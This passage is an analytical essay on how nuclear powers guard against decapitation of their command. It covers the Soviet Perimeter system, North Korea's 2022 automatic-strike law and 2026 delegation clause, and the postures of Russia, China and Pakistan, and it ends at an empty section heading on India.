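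Specialists disagree about whether the Soviet Union also planned to launch on warning. Blair argued that this became central to Soviet strategy as warning systems improved. American intelligence reported in the late 1970s that as much as 70 percent of the Soviet intercontinental missile force could launch in about three minutes. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos. Soviet radars could not detect missiles far enough away to give leaders time to decide, and satellites did little to change that.

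Podvig's account relies partly on a former Soviet official who worked on these programmes and might want them to look careful. His view also seems to have changed, because *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book he edited, treats launch on warning as one of the main Soviet options. But missiles that can launch in three minutes are also useful to a government that plans to fire after the first warheads have landed. Podvig says this was the aim of a costly programme in the early 1980s to harden missiles so they could take off while neighbouring silos were under attack.

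The Soviet command procedure was designed to avoid a rushed decision. After a warning, the leader would hold a conference call with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig thinks the leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. If the three agreed, they would send a "preliminary command", which made a launch physically possible but did not order one. They could therefore send it on doubtful evidence and wait for explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire.

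### How Perimeter works

Perimeter was a backup for the case in which the leaders sent the preliminary command but died before they could order a launch. Podvig and the 2001 chapter describe roughly this sequence:

1. The leaders send the preliminary command, during a crisis or after a warning of attack. It also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions are met.
2. The post checks whether it has lost contact with the leaders and the General Staff.
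3. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory, using seismic shocks and other effects.
4. If contact is gone and there have been explosions, the post can launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads.
5. The rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes that unlock the weapons.
6. Missiles in silos that receive the signal can take off without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers can probably receive it too.

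The Soviet Union tested much of this on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, a simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order from space to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing remarkable about them.

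Everyone agrees that Perimeter could bypass the missile crews. The main dispute, over step 4, is whether the people in the reserve post would make a decision or just operate the equipment. Blair's 1993 account is the most alarming. He wrote that a small team had to carry out certain mechanical procedures but the rest was "totally automated", with devices that detected the explosions and the loss of contact and then formed the launch order themselves.

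The journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* gave the people in the bunker a much larger role. Daily Kos (2009) published a similar account, in which three or four duty officers sit in a concrete globe deep underground with a checklist. If they confirm that the leaders have switched the system on, that contact with them is lost and that nuclear weapons have exploded, the officers have the authority to launch. In this account, Soviet designers also planned a fully automatic version, the real "Dead Hand", but abandoned it because they thought it too risky.

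Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter and was one of Hoffman's sources, also described a system that included people, but he was more interested in its effect on leaders. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he said in the History News Network's *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. A leader who got an unclear warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, instead of choosing between firing at once and perhaps never firing.

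The retired Soviet officials in the 1995 study disagreed about whether the military had deployed an automatic trigger. General Andrian Danilevich said that it had explored one but stopped work because the trigger was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others said that it had deployed one, for use only in a crisis. Podvig cites Soviet documents that may explain some of the confusion. In the 1980s officials discussed switching on an automatic mode when tension was high and telling the enemy about it, much as Lowther and McGiffin later proposed for the United States. The idea did not win enough support, and the documents indicate that the system never operated that way. According to the 2001 chapter, officials feared they might be unable to stop the countdown once it had started.

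The documents are stronger evidence than memories of a secret system, so Perimeter probably required two human decisions. The leaders had to authorise it in advance, and someone in the reserve post had to order the launch. But Podvig says outsiders don't know how much freedom that person had. An officer ordered to fire when three conditions are met may not think he is deciding anything.

Fear of decapitation explains Perimeter better than it explains most of the American measures, because the system has little use unless the normal chain of command has failed. Blair dates the design to the 1970s, when the more obvious threats were American submarines and long-range missiles, so the Pershing II can't have been the original reason. Highly centralised control also made the danger of decapitation worse. The defence industry may have contributed too. Officials in the 1995 study complained that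 it used its influence to build weapons the armed forces had not asked for, although they did not cite Perimeter as an example.

Like the United States, the Soviet Union combined this looser arrangement with stronger command posts. It planned mobile posts on trains and aircraft for use in a crisis, and dug very deep ones in the Urals. It also kept Perimeter secret, so the system did little to discourage an American attack on Moscow. A 1987 treaty banned the Pershing II, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 1991. In 1993 Blair reported that Russia was still modernising Perimeter and keeping it on alert.

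## How North Korea has responded

South Korea openly plans to strike North Korea's missile launchers and leaders. In September 2022, North Korea passed a law that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command. North Korea published this law, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union kept secret their plans to retaliate without their leaders. A revised North Korean constitution, which South Korea released in May 2026, also lets North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons. The law was passed more than three years before the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026, and the delegation clause may also predate the killing, although press reports tied both measures to it. Outsiders know very little about how North Korea's forces would behave in practice.

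### South Korea's strike plans

South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on missile defences and two plans for conventional strikes. "Kill Chain" calls for pre-emptive attacks on North Korea's missiles, and possibly its senior leaders, if a North Korean attack appears imminent. A Reuters analysis by Josh Smith (2022), *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*, dates the plan to about 2012. "Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation" calls for strikes after a North Korean attack. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence researcher, writes in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that it would target the North's leadership and main military facilities.

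South Korea's Kill Chain plan gives Kim more reason to fear a surprise attack, because South Korea would judge for itself whether a North Korean attack was imminent, and could be wrong. The Cato Institute describes the plan's aim as hitting North Korea's leaders before they can order a launch, which works only if they get little or no warning.

South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol gave Kill Chain new prominence after taking office in May 2022 and spent heavily on stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles that could carry it out. Josh Smith adds that American war plans also imply strikes on the leadership in Pyongyang. In 2017 the Trump administration denied planning a limited "bloody nose" strike on Kim but privately updated its plans for a decapitation strike, according to a book by journalist Bob Woodward. South Korea has since added the Hyunmoo-5, a missile that could reach Pyongyang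 within minutes.

AI may make these plans look more dangerous to Kim. 38 North's July 2026 article *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* urges South Korea to build an AI-driven "kill web" of satellites and drone swarms. Software would recognise mobile missile launchers automatically and cut the delay between finding one and firing at it to almost nothing. Such a network could presumably look for mobile command posts too. This is only a proposal, and it came after North Korea's legal changes, so it can't explain them.

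### From the 2013 law to the 2026 constitution

North Korea's parliament passed its first nuclear weapons law on 1 April 2013. Cheon (2013) goes through all ten articles in *The Kim Jong-un Regime's "Byungjin" (Parallel Development) Policy*. Article 4 allowed nuclear use only on the final order of the army's supreme commander, Kim Jong-un. No article provided for his death, so the law, read literally, left nobody to order retaliation if an enemy killed him before he could.

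Parliament replaced this law on 8 September 2022, and the state news agency, KCNA, published the new one the next day as *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). Article 3 still gives Kim sole command, now as president of state affairs, the head of the government's top body, and sets up a "state nuclear forces command organization" to help him, whose members he appoints. If an attack by hostile forces puts the command system in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. Davenport's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (2022) notes that this provision was new and that American and South Korean forces had rehearsed decapitation strikes together.

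The trigger is very broad because it requires neither Kim's death nor a nuclear attack. Perimeter, by contrast, required nuclear explosions, and American commanders in Eisenhower's time had to confirm a nuclear attack before they could retaliate on their own authority. North Korea's wording means an enemy can't avoid the threat by using conventional missiles, which is a weakness of most "dead hand" schemes. But it could also cover an attack on a radar or cable that nuclear command shared with the army.

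The 2022 law also allows Kim to strike first. In APLN's *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, Jun Bong-geun, a former South Korean presidential adviser, lists five situations in which North Korea might use nuclear weapons, including when it judges an attack on its leadership to be imminent. Kim could therefore fire before a Kill Chain strike began, or rely on the automatic plan to retaliate afterwards.

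In September 2023 North Korea wrote its policy of building up its nuclear forces into the constitution, according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). The text released in 2026 goes further by giving Kim command of the nuclear forces and stating that he "may delegate" decisions about their use to an official nuclear command organisation (Article 89, in the English version in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*).

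| Text | Who can order nuclear use | Provision for an attack on nuclear command |
|---|---|---|
| Law of April 2013 | Kim, as supreme commander | None |
| Law of September 2022 | Kim, with help from a command organisation he appoints | Automatic and immediate strike, under a plan decided in advance |
| Article 89 of the constitution, as released in 2026 | Kim, or a state nuclear command body if he delegates to it | None stated, though delegation could help in one |

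### What was new in May 2026

The automatic strike was already in Article 3 of North Korea's 2022 nuclear policy law when many news reports presented it as a new policy in May 2026. The News International quoted it from a "revised Article 3" of the law. Fox News called it an "updated provision" and said that South Korean intelligence had briefed officials on the update. Apart from small differences in translation, the sentence they quoted is the same as the one in the 2022 law, which Josh Smith quoted in September 2022, so it is no evidence that North Korea reworded the law in 2026. The sentence doesn't appear in Article 89 of the constitution or in the constitution's chapter on defence.

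South Korea's intelligence agency briefed parliament behind closed doors on 7 May, and the public accounts come from lawmakers. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea dials down hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (2026), the agency thought the constitution "significantly toned down hostility" towards the South and suggested that the North wanted to keep the situation as it was. Asia Business Daily's *NIS* covers Kim's nuclear authority and his growing personal power. Neither account mentions an automatic strike. The agency might have discussed one in private, but these accounts do not support the claim that it announced a new policy.

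The English-language accounts also misstate the delegation clause. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) says in its main text that Kim "should" delegate, but its side-by-side translation has "may also delegate". Cha and Han's *북한 新헌법의 의미* ("The Meaning of North Korea's New Constitution", 2026) quotes the Korean wording, which means "may also delegate", so Kim is allowed to delegate but not required to. Asia Business Daily quotes the agency as saying that nuclear authority "has been delegated to the Chairman", meaning Kim, although the clause covers delegation by him.

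The new element, then, was a constitutional power to delegate, though it may not have changed much. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the clause only codified existing plans for a war or a decapitation strike.

### A plan made in advance, or authority handed over

Smith and Bernstein had just finished their study of how North Korea might retaliate without Kim when the 2022 law appeared. They thought the law came closest to the automatic model, one of five in their study. In 38 North, they read "automatically" as still involving people, rather than a machine that fires by itself, because the command organisation is to assist Kim "in the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution". They thought Kim would probably prepare an order in advance that assigned the available weapons to launch sites and targets. If an attack endangered him, his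 staff would pass the order on quickly, and surviving leaders would not be expected to review it.

On this reading, people would still detect the attack, send the order and fire the missiles, but they wouldn't choose the targets or reconsider whether to retaliate.

Other specialists read the same sentence differently. Lee compares the arrangement to Perimeter and thinks that finding delegation in the law would be "an excessive interpretation". He expects North Korea to need a long time to build such a system. Perimeter probably kept an officer in the process, so his reading may be closer to Smith and Bernstein's than it first appears. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters in 2022 that a technical "fail deadly" system seemed unlikely for the time being. He expected North Korea to rely on a senior official, whose confirmation that Kim was dead would release the weapons.

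Delegation would let members of the command organisation decide how to respond. They could conclude that a report of Kim's death was false, pick a smaller target, wait, negotiate a ceasefire, or refuse to retaliate. Smith and Bernstein suggest that the United States and South Korea might offer a designated heir a "golden parachute" in return for holding fire. The two countries could hardly make such an offer if the launch crews already had a plan to carry out.

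Article 89 does not specify when Kim would delegate authority, which weapons he would include or whether the recipients would need to lose contact with him first. He could use it to pre-delegate authority to the organisation, or to let it manage a war that he had already decided to fight with nuclear weapons. Either way, he has to act while he is alive, so Article 89 would not help North Korea retaliate if an enemy killed him without warning before he had ever used the power. The automatic plan of 2022 is meant for that case.

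Delegation to a group also works only if the group survives. Suppose a surprise attack has a 60% chance of killing Kim before he can act, and the same chance of killing the members of the command organisation. If they are in separate places and the outcomes are independent, the chance of killing both is 36%. If they are all in one bunker, the chance is about 60%. With four independent backups in different places, the chance of killing Kim and all four would be about 8%. But Smith and Bernstein note in their longer study that naming more successors would add to the domestic dangers that Kim may fear most.

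### Did Khamenei's killing move Pyongyang?

Israel killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and North Korea's parliament adopted its latest constitutional revision on 23 March. The timing makes it plausible that events in Iran prompted the revision. Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea at Kookmin University in Seoul, told reporters that "Iran was the wake-up call", but he said in the same interview that automatic retaliation might already have been policy.

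Kill Chain can explain the automatic strike clause of 2022, but Khamenei's death can't, because it came later. In his speech on the new law, Kim named Kill Chain and its related strategies as a justification for his nuclear programme. He was also interested in the fate of other governments long before 2026. Cheon records that in March 2013 Kim cited the Balkans and the Middle East as warnings of what happens to countries that give up their means of deterrence.

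The delegation clause is harder to date. North Korean state media never published the full constitution. According to 38 North's *Paving the Way for Hostile Coexistence?* (2026), the text that reached South Korea appears to combine revisions from October 2024, January 2025 and March 2026. If parliament added the clause in either of the first two revisions, it predates both Israel's attack on Iran's commanders in June 2025 and Khamenei's death. A copy of the constitution from early 2025 would show whether his death could have prompted the clause.

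Even if the delegation clause dates from March 2026, most of the constitutional revision had other purposes. It dropped the goal of unification with the South, defined North Korea's territory and enlarged Kim's powers over parliament and the cabinet. Kim had been calling for constitutional changes since January 2024, though officials could have added one sentence about delegation in three weeks. That sentence may also have been part of the effort to spell out his powers.

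North Korea's public reaction to the war is weak evidence of how threatened Kim felt. Its foreign ministry condemned the American and Israeli attack the day after it began. But according to Reuters (2026), South Korean intelligence told lawmakers in April that Pyongyang had issued no public condolences for Khamenei and seemed to be keeping open the possibility of a new relationship with Washington. Kim could have been badly frightened and kept quiet for diplomatic reasons.

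Cha and Han think that the wars in Ukraine and Iran taught North Korea that keeping nuclear weapons is far more useful than trading them away. That lesson doesn't address who should control the weapons. If Kim looked to Iran for lessons about command, he may have been more interested in the fact that after Khamenei died, Iranian units kept firing, reportedly on orders they had received in advance.

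Changes in North Korea's arsenal give it another reason to delegate launch authority. In 2022 North Korea signalled that it might soon give short-range "tactical" nuclear weapons to front-line units. The Institute for the Study of War points out that mobile units hiding in remote areas may lose contact with the leadership and be unable to take part in retaliation. The arsenal is also growing. 38 North's article on nuclear doctrine gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with enough new material each year for roughly 7 to 18 more.

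Smith and Bernstein argued in 2022 that an automatic plan would not support limited strikes in a regional war. They thought a strategy built on such strikes would force Kim to reconsider his command arrangements. Article 89 is the sort of change they expected, and their reasoning did not depend on later events in Iran.

Kill Chain, the spread of tactical weapons and the killing of Khamenei all gave Kim reasons to delegate launch authority. The first two would probably have been enough without the third. Events in Iran may have made delegation seem more urgent, or affected which plans he put into the constitution, but the evidence doesn't show that they changed his mind.

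### Kim and his generals

If only Kim can launch, an enemy can gain more by killing him, but anyone else who can launch may become a threat to him. Kim has replaced his senior officers much more often than his father and grandfather did, which Smith and Bernstein take as a sign that he distrusts them. Delegating launch authority in advance would also imply that other people are fit to make the country's most important decision, and some North Koreans might then ask why Kim has to make all the others.

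Smith and Bernstein describe one way for Kim to keep control. A party organisation could hold the warheads while the army's missile force held the missiles somewhere else, so that neither could launch a nuclear weapon alone. In a crisis, Kim would order them to bring the two together. With this arrangement, though, an enemy could bomb the storage sites, cut the roads and watch for visible preparations. The crews would also have less practice with complete weapons.

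Submarines would rule out this kind of separation because they have to leave port with their warheads fitted. Some specialists Smith and Bernstein interviewed thought Kim might send them out early in a crisis with orders to fire at set targets unless they received a "no-go" message within a certain time. Jamming the radio would then cause a launch instead of preventing one. Others thought this too risky for Kim and doubted that he would put nuclear weapons to sea soon.

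Smith and Bernstein expected Kim to loosen control if he feared an imminent foreign attack, and to tighten it if his hold on power weakened at home. By that reasoning, a leader who feels secure at home can delegate with less risk. NK News' *Why North Korea dropped a reference to 'defending' Kim Jong Un* interprets the removal of that phrase from the constitution in 2023 as a sign that he had eliminated the military threats he perceived to his rule. The 2026 text of the constitution also ended parliament's power to remove him. Cha and Han are less sure that he feels secure, and suggest that a recent reorganisation of his security services may mean the old methods of repression were not working well.

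Article 89's choice of recipient looks like a compromise. Kim can hand authority to a body whose members he picks, under a commission he chairs, without giving it directly to generals in the field. That reduces the danger of a coup more than it helps units that have lost contact. A missile crew cut off from Pyongyang would also be cut off from the command organisation, so it would have no authority to launch unless the organisation had already passed that authority down.

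### Declared law and known practice

North Korea's laws show what it wants others to believe, and perhaps what it intends, but not that its forces can carry out the plans. In 2018 Kim announced that he had a nuclear button on his desk, but according to a study the Nautilus Institute published afterwards, it was unclear whether this meant North Korea had a complete command system. Most of the people Smith and Bernstein interviewed before the 2022 law thought North Korean statements on the subject were still aspirational.

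Cha and Han describe a "nuclear trigger" system, introduced in 2023, that covers every step from Kim's order to the use of a weapon. North Korea has also held exercises simulating tactical strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. 38 North's doctrine article treats these exercises as evidence of skill in authenticating orders and handling warheads. But North Korea chooses which exercises to publicise, and a unit that carries out Kim's order quickly may not know what to do if no order comes.

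An automatic plan also requires a reliable way to detect an attack on command. Lee considers North Korea's early warning weak, so its officers might have to rely on explosions, broken communications or reports from people on the spot, which could take time to confirm. A launch meant to happen "immediately" might then come hours later, or before anyone had worked out what was happening.

The way North Korea released the two texts suggests that they had different audiences. It published the 2022 law in English within a day, as a government trying to deter an attack would. It kept Article 89, the delegation clause, out of state media, and the world learned of it from South Korea. Kim may have expected the text to leak, but the clause is still better evidence of a change in internal rules than of a public threat.

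North Korea's actions would be better evidence. A designated successor with a separate command centre would suggest devolution. Training in which elite units launched after losing contact with Pyongyang would suggest pre-delegation. Even then, Smith and Bernstein warn, Kim could adopt one arrangement today and another in the next crisis. Davenport likewise doubts that a law from a largely symbolic parliament would constrain him if his needs changed. An enemy planning to kill him would therefore have to guess which arrangement was in force.

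## How Russia, China, Pakistan, India and the United States stand now

Russia, China, Pakistan, India and the United States can all imagine an enemy attacking their nuclear command, but none has published a policy like North Korea's automatic strike. Russia and the United States have long been able to launch on warning, and China appears to be acquiring the same ability. India has approved alternate chains of command without saying who belongs to them. None of the five admits that its officers can launch without a political decision. It is hard to tell how much these arrangements come from fear of decapitation, because each government also wants to protect its missiles, impress its enemies and control its own generals.

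### Russia

In December 2022, Vladimir Putin told reporters that the United States had a concept of a disarming strike, which would use accurate modern weapons to destroy an enemy's command posts. He suggested that Russia might adopt a similar concept. He also said that Russia's existing plan was to launch when its warning system reported a missile attack.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) is the official English text of Russia's current rules, which replaced a 2020 version. Four of its conditions for nuclear use matter here:

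| Condition | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming ballistic missiles | Reliable data that missiles are attacking Russia or its allies | Same |
| Attack on nuclear command | Attack on critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Nearly the same, but now covers "elements" of critical infrastructure |
| Incoming aircraft, cruise missiles or drones | None | Reliable data on a massive launch, once the weapons cross Russia's border |
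| Conventional war | Threat to "the very existence of the state" | "Critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |

The condition on command covers any enemy action, nuclear or not, that affects the relevant infrastructure, so a cyberattack might qualify. The new condition on aircraft and drones fills a gap in the 2020 text, under which Russia could respond before impact only to ballistic missiles. A conventional attack on leaders in Moscow might well come by cruise missile or stealthy aircraft instead.

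The war in Ukraine explains the timing of that addition better than fear of decapitation does, though that fear is a plausible reason for it. Liang and Mutalov (2024), in *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*, report that Putin announced the main changes in September 2024, after several ministries had worked on them for a year. Western governments were then debating whether to let Ukraine fire their missiles deep into Russia. Putin signed the new text as Ukraine struck the Bryansk region with American-made missiles, according to Russia Matters' *New Principles of Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Liberalize Conditions for Use, Unsurprisingly*. Baev (2026) argues that Russia's failure to win a meaningful victory in Ukraine drove its leaders to experiment with using the nuclear arsenal for political purposes. The condition on command was already in the 2020 text, so it is better evidence that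 Russia fears decapitation.

Events since 2023 suggest that Russia treats these conditions as permission to use nuclear weapons, not as an obligation. Drones exploded over the Kremlin in May 2023, and Russia called it an attempt on Putin's life. Ukrainian drones later damaged Russian missile-warning radars, which the command condition seems to cover. In June 2025 drones that Ukraine had hidden in lorries hit nuclear-capable bombers at several bases. That December the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Ukraine had attacked one of Putin's residences with 91 drones, which Ukraine denied. Lavrov promised retaliation and a tougher line in peace talks. Ukraine has also sent more than a hundred drones a night across the border on many nights, which could meet the new condition if Russia read it literally.

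Russia did not use nuclear weapons in any of these cases. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have disabled the whole Russian command system. Russia might interpret a similar attack by the United States very differently. Russian policy is also deliberately vague, listing uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle of deterrence.

Officially, Russia's president decides whether to launch, and command is centralised. Russia's options include launch on warning. It also has Perimeter, a back-up system for retaliating if its leaders are dead, which the head of its missile forces said in 2011 still existed and was on duty. Russia has deep bunkers too, and in 2020 Putin said that a new and extremely well-protected command post for the nuclear forces was nearly complete.

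### China's move towards launch on warning

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and now has an estimated 620. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that China's leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011 and concluded that their small force might not survive an American attack. Zhang thinks the arsenal's growth will depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

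That is mainly a fear of losing missiles, but China also has reason to expect attacks on its command in a war over Taiwan. Foreign Policy's *Is the U.S. Ready for War with China?* (2025) describes how such a war might open under current American doctrine. In this scenario, the United States fires more than 33,000 precision weapons at over 8,500 locations, including command centres, while cyberattacks paralyse China's leaders.

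The fullest official account of China's response is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The department thinks China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, which is similar to launch on warning. China launched two more satellites that probably carry infrared sensors. Such satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can then probably confirm the attack. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. It has probably put missiles in more than 100 of its roughly 320 new silos.

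If an alert comes four minutes after launch, leaders have 26 minutes before impact for a missile with a 30-minute flight, and 11 minutes for a submarine-launched missile with a 15-minute flight. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Hans Kristensen, a specialist on nuclear arsenals, expects leaders to have only a couple of minutes of that time to deliberate.

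Other analysts are more cautious about how far China has gone. In *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) writes that his team at the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm the 100 loaded silos, though the Pentagon may have had other intelligence. In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, Logan and Saunders (2025) judged that China had the warning systems, ready missiles and command arrangements for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture but did not appear to have adopted it yet. Cheng thinks China is likely adopting it, but that outsiders can't tell how many silos it will cover or how sure of an attack the leaders will need to be before launching.

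Protecting the silos is probably China's main motive for launch on warning. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes a model in which no more than two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles would survive a first strike, even with all the new silos full. The silos would force an attacker to use more weapons, but they would add little to China's ability to retaliate unless the missiles were launched before the attack arrived. American officials made a similar argument for launch on warning in the 1970s. Chinese interest in the idea also predates recent advances in AI. Cheng quotes a 2013 Chinese military textbook that recommends launching once China is certain that nuclear missiles are on the way, but before they explode.

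China's new sensors are designed to detect ballistic missiles, so a stealth bomber or low-flying cruise missile might reach Beijing without triggering them. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) finds that Chinese military writers want China to detect such weapons in order to shoot them down, not to launch a nuclear counterstrike. The new posture would therefore do little against the kind of attack that killed Ali Khamenei.

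Some Chinese researchers want AI warning software to combine data from different sensors, separate real attacks from false alarms and give leaders more time. But Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper argued against doing so, citing false alarms from 1980 and 1983. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

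### What China says about it

The Chinese government has neither confirmed nor clearly denied the change. In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, it said it was improving early warning, command and control, rapid response and the survivability of its forces. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that this falls short of confirming the American claim. When reporters asked about the loaded silos, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not address the details and accused the United States of seeking a pretext to upgrade its own arsenal, according to The Edge Singapore.

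One reason for this silence may be China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, "at any time and under any circumstances". The 2013 textbook describes launch on warning as compatible with the pledge, since the enemy would already have fired. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said such a launch would violate the pledge (Cheng reports both views). China could not be sure an incoming missile was nuclear until it exploded, and if the warning were false or the warhead conventional, China would have used nuclear weapons first.

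Taken literally, the pledge also rules out nuclear retaliation for a conventional strike that kills China's leaders. But a 2004 Chinese missile-force manual lists conventional attacks on nuclear facilities or political centres, and threats to the regime, as possible reasons for "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", though mainly by making nuclear threats. Cheng thinks China still follows the pledge but would probably consider abandoning it to survive. If so, an enemy who tried to kill Xi with conventional missiles could not rely on China to keep the pledge.

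### China's leaders and their new bunker

China shows little sign of delegating launch authority. Xi has the final say on nuclear use, and regional military commands are probably outside the chain of command, according to a US Air Force think tank's study reported by The Washington Times (2024). Xi's military purges suggest that he doesn't trust his generals enough to delegate it to them. The US Department of Defense lists two commanders of the missile force among those he removed. The Central Military Commission, which controls nuclear launches, began its term with seven members, but by the end of January 2026 investigations had left only Xi and one general active. That leaves few obvious people to take over if Xi dies.

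China seems to be building its leaders a safer place to command from. In January 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of a construction site about 30 kilometres south-west of Beijing, covering roughly 1,500 acres (six square kilometres). American intelligence officials thought it would be the world's largest military command centre, ten times the size of the Pentagon, according to The Express Tribune's *China building world's largest military command centre to protect leaders* (2025). A former American official told the Financial Times, in an article reposted as *Beijing military city*, that the site would probably replace a Cold War command centre in the Western Hills. He thought Chinese leaders might expect it to protect them better against bunker-busters, and even nuclear weapons.

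If he is right, this is China's most direct response to the danger of decapitation. The evidence comes mostly from unnamed American officials, and neither the size of the site nor its reported tunnels show how deep the bunkers are. The project became public before the first American strikes on Fordow, so those strikes did not cause it.

### The strike on Nur Khan

India hit Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi on the night of 9–10 May 2025, during four days of fighting with Pakistan. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, confirmed in December that the attack had damaged the base and injured people, according to The Hitavada's *Pak’s Foreign Minister confirms India’sstrikes on Nur Khan Air Base in May* (2025). The base is just over a mile from the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons (Business Today's *Pak's nukes under US control* (2025)).

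India had ordinary military reasons to attack the Nur Khan air base. IANS's *Op-Sindoor* lists airborne radar planes, refuelling aircraft and drones among the equipment there. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2025), an Indian institute, says the missiles hit air force command facilities. But a former American official told The New York Times that Pakistan's deepest fear was the decapitation of its nuclear command, and that the strike could be read as a warning that India could do this. The Week's *Indian strike on Rawalpindi's Nur Khan air base alarmed US* (2025) and The Express Tribune also carried the official's account.

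The public evidence doesn't show which of these effects India intended, and it may have wanted both. The accuracy of the strike suggests that India chose not to hit the nuclear headquarters, since it could presumably have aimed at a target a mile away instead. That would have done little to reassure commanders in Rawalpindi while the missiles were in the air. Reports also circulated that India had hit Kirana Hills, a rumoured nuclear storage site, but a senior Indian air force officer denied it, according to The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026).

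Rana Sanaullah, a Pakistani adviser, spoke of having 30 to 45 seconds to judge the missile. His figure is plausible if the missile flew low, because ground radar can detect a very low-flying missile only within 30 or 40 kilometres, and a BrahMos covers nearly a kilometre a second. No government could hold a conference in that time, let alone order a considered launch.

The strike alarmed officials in Washington, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*. Pakistan's reaction is less clear. On 10 May its military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but the defence minister soon said no meeting had taken place. The announcement may itself have been a nuclear signal. A ceasefire followed that day, and there is no public evidence that Pakistan moved warheads or changed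 who could launch them.

### Pakistan's reforms and its short-range weapons

On 13 November 2025 Pakistan amended its constitution to create a Chief of Defence Forces, a post held by the army chief, Asim Munir. The Week reports that he will head the Strategic Plans Division and concludes that this gives the army control of nuclear launches. The army already dominated nuclear policy, so the practical change may be smaller than The Week suggests.

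The reform concentrates authority, while a government worried mainly about decapitation would probably spread it. The same amendment also reorganised the courts and gave Munir legal immunity for life, so domestic power explains it better than the strike on Nur Khan does. The Army Rocket Force for conventional missiles, which Pakistan announced in August 2025, looks more like a lesson from the fighting. It could let Pakistan answer another Indian strike without using nuclear weapons.

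Pakistan seems to have worried about its nuclear command long before 2025. In another paper, the Centre for Air Power Studies claims that Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division took on building at least 21 underground facilities. The institute is Indian and partisan, so its count needs independent confirmation.

The debate over delegation in Pakistan is mostly about the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, first tested in 2011. Pakistan built it to deter India from sending tanks across the border. To be useful, the launchers would have to be close to the fighting, where Indian forces could overrun them or jam their radios. A tank column moving at 20 kilometres an hour could cover the missile's full range in three hours. Critics therefore argue that Pakistan would have to give local commanders launch authority early in a war, or accept that the weapons might never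 be fired.

Pakistani officials say that the National Command Authority keeps control of every weapon, including the Nasr. They have good reasons to mean it, since a local commander might start a nuclear war over a lost skirmish, and militants have attacked Pakistani bases. Pakistan could keep control and still use the Nasr by releasing the codes only once a war began, much like Narang's late transfer of the ability to launch. No public document shows which plan it has chosen. The uncertainty helps Pakistan, because an Indian general can't be sure that killing the leaders in Rawalpindi would stop a battery near the border.

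The war in Iran may have made dispersed command more attractive. In April 2026 a Pakistani air-power institute, the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies (2026), compared the attack on Iran's leaders with the fighting of 2025. It attributed the Iranian system's survival partly to its forces' "mosaic" command structure, in which local units can carry on alone. But it stressed that two nuclear-armed neighbours face limits that did not apply in Iran. The comparison is one institute's opinion and does not show that policy has changed.

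### India

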